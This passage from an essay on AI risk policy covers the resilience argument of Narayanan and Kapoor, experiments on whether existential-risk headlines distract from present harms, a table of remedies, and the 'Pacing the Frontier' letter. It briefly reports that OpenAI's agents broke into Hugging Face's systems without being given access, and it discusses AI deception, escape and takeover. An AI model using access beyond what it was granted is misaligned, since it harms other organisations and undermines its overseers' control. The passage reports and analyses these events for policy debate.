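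They don't believe that policymakers can simply split the difference. Defence against a superintelligence requires a few governments or companies to control AI centrally, while defence against people who abuse AI requires keeping power and resources spread out. Measures against a lone superintelligence could therefore help somebody to become a dictator. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They sort policies for it into four groups:

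1. Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
2. Building up the means to respond, for example through research on risks, expertise in government and international cooperation.
3. Direct defences, such as early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers.
4. Measures that spread AI more widely, such as competition and open models.

They expect the first three groups to help whatever AI turns out to be, and hope that people on all sides can support them. The fourth would help if AI is normal but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend it cautiously, with readiness to change course. This is a version of the argument for a plan that still works if some of its assumptions are wrong, and it requires less agreement about probabilities than the table above does.

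Kapoor and Narayanan develop their objection to drastic measures in a follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call a measure more "extraordinary" the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens those who aren't directly responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Their historical example is encryption software, which the US government once tried to keep from spreading by imposing export controls and opening a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations reversed the policy, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

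They also doubt that restrictions would delay the spread of AI by much. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, but the methods for building AI are widely known. They estimate that public models are at most a few months behind the best ones. AISI's estimate for hacking is similar, at four to seven months. A delay that short helps mainly if defenders use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker on takeover. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual early impacts don't show that AI is continuous with past technologies. An AI could spread slowly through the economy for years and then improve very quickly. The Hugging Face break-in also fits poorly with the idea that AI has to earn its access, since nobody had given those agents access to another company's systems. But OpenAI stopped the runs and changed its procedures, much as they would predict. They had called deceptive behaviour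 an engineering problem, and the events of July 2026 suggest that it is at least a hard one.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

Both sides make testable claims about attention. The most common is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people discuss risks in public, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today.

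Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

The experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

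In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The study's best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the effect did not appear in the third experiment, which was larger and partly meant to check the earlier two. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

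*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the result as support for a general rule that one worry about AI seldom displaces another. The experiments don't support so broad a rule. Participants saw one set of headlines and answered immediately, so their answers are weak evidence about the effects of years of news coverage. They could also rate every risk highly, because nothing required them to choose between risks. No other team seems to have repeated the study.

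The dilution argument needs evidence of the opposite effect, that hearing about nearer or more ordinary harms makes people care less about takeover. Hoes and Gilardi's article mainly studies the effects of headlines about existential risk. The people whose attention matters most in this dispute are researchers, officials and funders, who have fixed budgets and limited time. A grantmaker who funds work on coups has to take the money from something else unless the total budget grows.

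By McAleese's estimates, the number of technical safety researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025, while the list of risks was getting longer. That growth makes it unlikely that the new topics left alignment with few researchers, but it doesn't show how many more people would have worked on alignment if risks such as coups had not been added. A better test would give professional grantmakers the same budget and proposals, and randomly vary whether their briefing described one kind of catastrophe or seven.

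### Remedies that help with several risks

Funders have to choose between risks less often when one measure reduces several of them. The table sorts the main proposals by which risks they reduce and which they could make worse.

| Remedy | Risks it reduces | Risk it could increase |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Hidden goals, secret loyalties, dangerous abilities | Little, unless the auditors answer to someone who wants power |
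| Security at AI companies | Theft of models, tampering by insiders, escape by an AI | Secrecy could hide new abilities from outsiders |
| Transparency | Most of them, because other people can react in time | Details could help attackers or rivals |
| Slowing development | Misalignment, misuse, races, gradual disempowerment | Power concentration, if few people control the pace |
| One central project | Races, theft | Power concentration, and reliance on a single team |
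| Open-weight models | Monopoly, exclusive access | Misuse, and loss of control over what people build |

Audits, security and transparency come closest to serving everyone, since even a person who believes in none of the takeover scenarios can want an outsider to check what a company's model does. Kapoor and Narayanan say people on both sides of their debate accept transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research, but complain that the US federal government has not acted on them.

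A single central project and open-weight models each reduce some risks and increase others. Merging the leading laboratories would end the race between them and leave fewer places to guard, but it would also create the position that Nathan Reeves exploits in Forethought's story. Publishing a model's weights prevents any one ruler from having sole use of it and lets researchers and defenders study it, but it also gives criminals the model, and nobody can take it back. Someone who puts the chance of AI takeover at 95 per cent would probably accept a central project if it made a ban easier, while someone who thinks AI is a normal technology would refuse.

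Willison (2026) describes a letter defending open models, which Anthropic did not sign. Three days later, Amodei said in a company statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, but he warned about cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments with better models than America's. He was arguing from both misuse and concentration of power. A supporter of open models could use the second argument against him, because closed models leave control with a few companies.

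Slowing development looks like a shared remedy because more time would help with nearly every AI risk. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, counts "capability restraint" among the factors that safe development depends on, along with safety progress and risk evaluation. But delay would also prolong humanity's exposure to dangers that better AI might reduce, such as pandemics, and it could hand the lead to whoever did not slow down. The main difficulty is enforcement, because restraining every laboratory in the world would require control over the supply of computing power, and whoever had that control would be extremely powerful.

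### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Employees of competing AI companies jointly asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

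The signatories wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. Society might need "the option to buy time", but every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, and the invented race between laboratories A and B has the same structure. The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

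Amodei signed, as did Rohin Shah and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Most employees did not sign. Mowshowitz reproduces one count, based on workforce sizes from LinkedIn, in which 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the signatures and comments that the user akrolsmir saved that day, includes 70 comments, which give reasons from much of the longer list. Leo Gao of OpenAI feared a race towards an intelligence explosion. Jason Bohrer of Meta named cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and Francesca Surraco of Anthropic named labour markets, democratic institutions and the environment. In this case the longer list brought more allies, or at least did not stop them from supporting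 the same request. The commenters chose to write, so they may not represent the other signatories.

Soares thought the agreement had a drawback. He objected that the phrase "address emerging risks" was doing "double duty", because readers would think of models that sometimes break into other companies, while many signatories meant machines that replace humanity. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz agreed that this version was better, but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because the word "stop" would have lost many signatures.

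Vague wording does little harm in a request to prepare. It will cause more trouble when somebody has to design the tools, because people who had different risks in mind will want different tools. Luke Drago, who had written about the intelligence curse, signed the letter while warning that many proposals for a pause put control of AI into a few hands. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI worried that rules for public models alone would push the most advanced abilities into private systems that only a few people could use. Kapoor and Narayanan count international cooperation among the policies that help in any future, but not licensing every powerful model, and the letter doesn't choose between the two.

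The two camps may be closer on why extra time is useful. Altman said on a podcast that AI development might have to go more slowly so that society could "harden" against new abilities, which is much like what Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience. OpenAI has also proposed an international body that could slow the most advanced development so that "societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. A slowdown would help with both resilience and alignment only if people used the time to work on both.

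Some readers doubted that the government would listen. One commenter under Mowshowitz's post compared the signatories to the physicists who built nuclear weapons but had little influence on policy when they opposed them. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that officials know they can't judge which dangers are important, and that a credible public signal gives them cover to act. Drago's reason for signing was that a mechanism invented in a crisis was sure to be bad.
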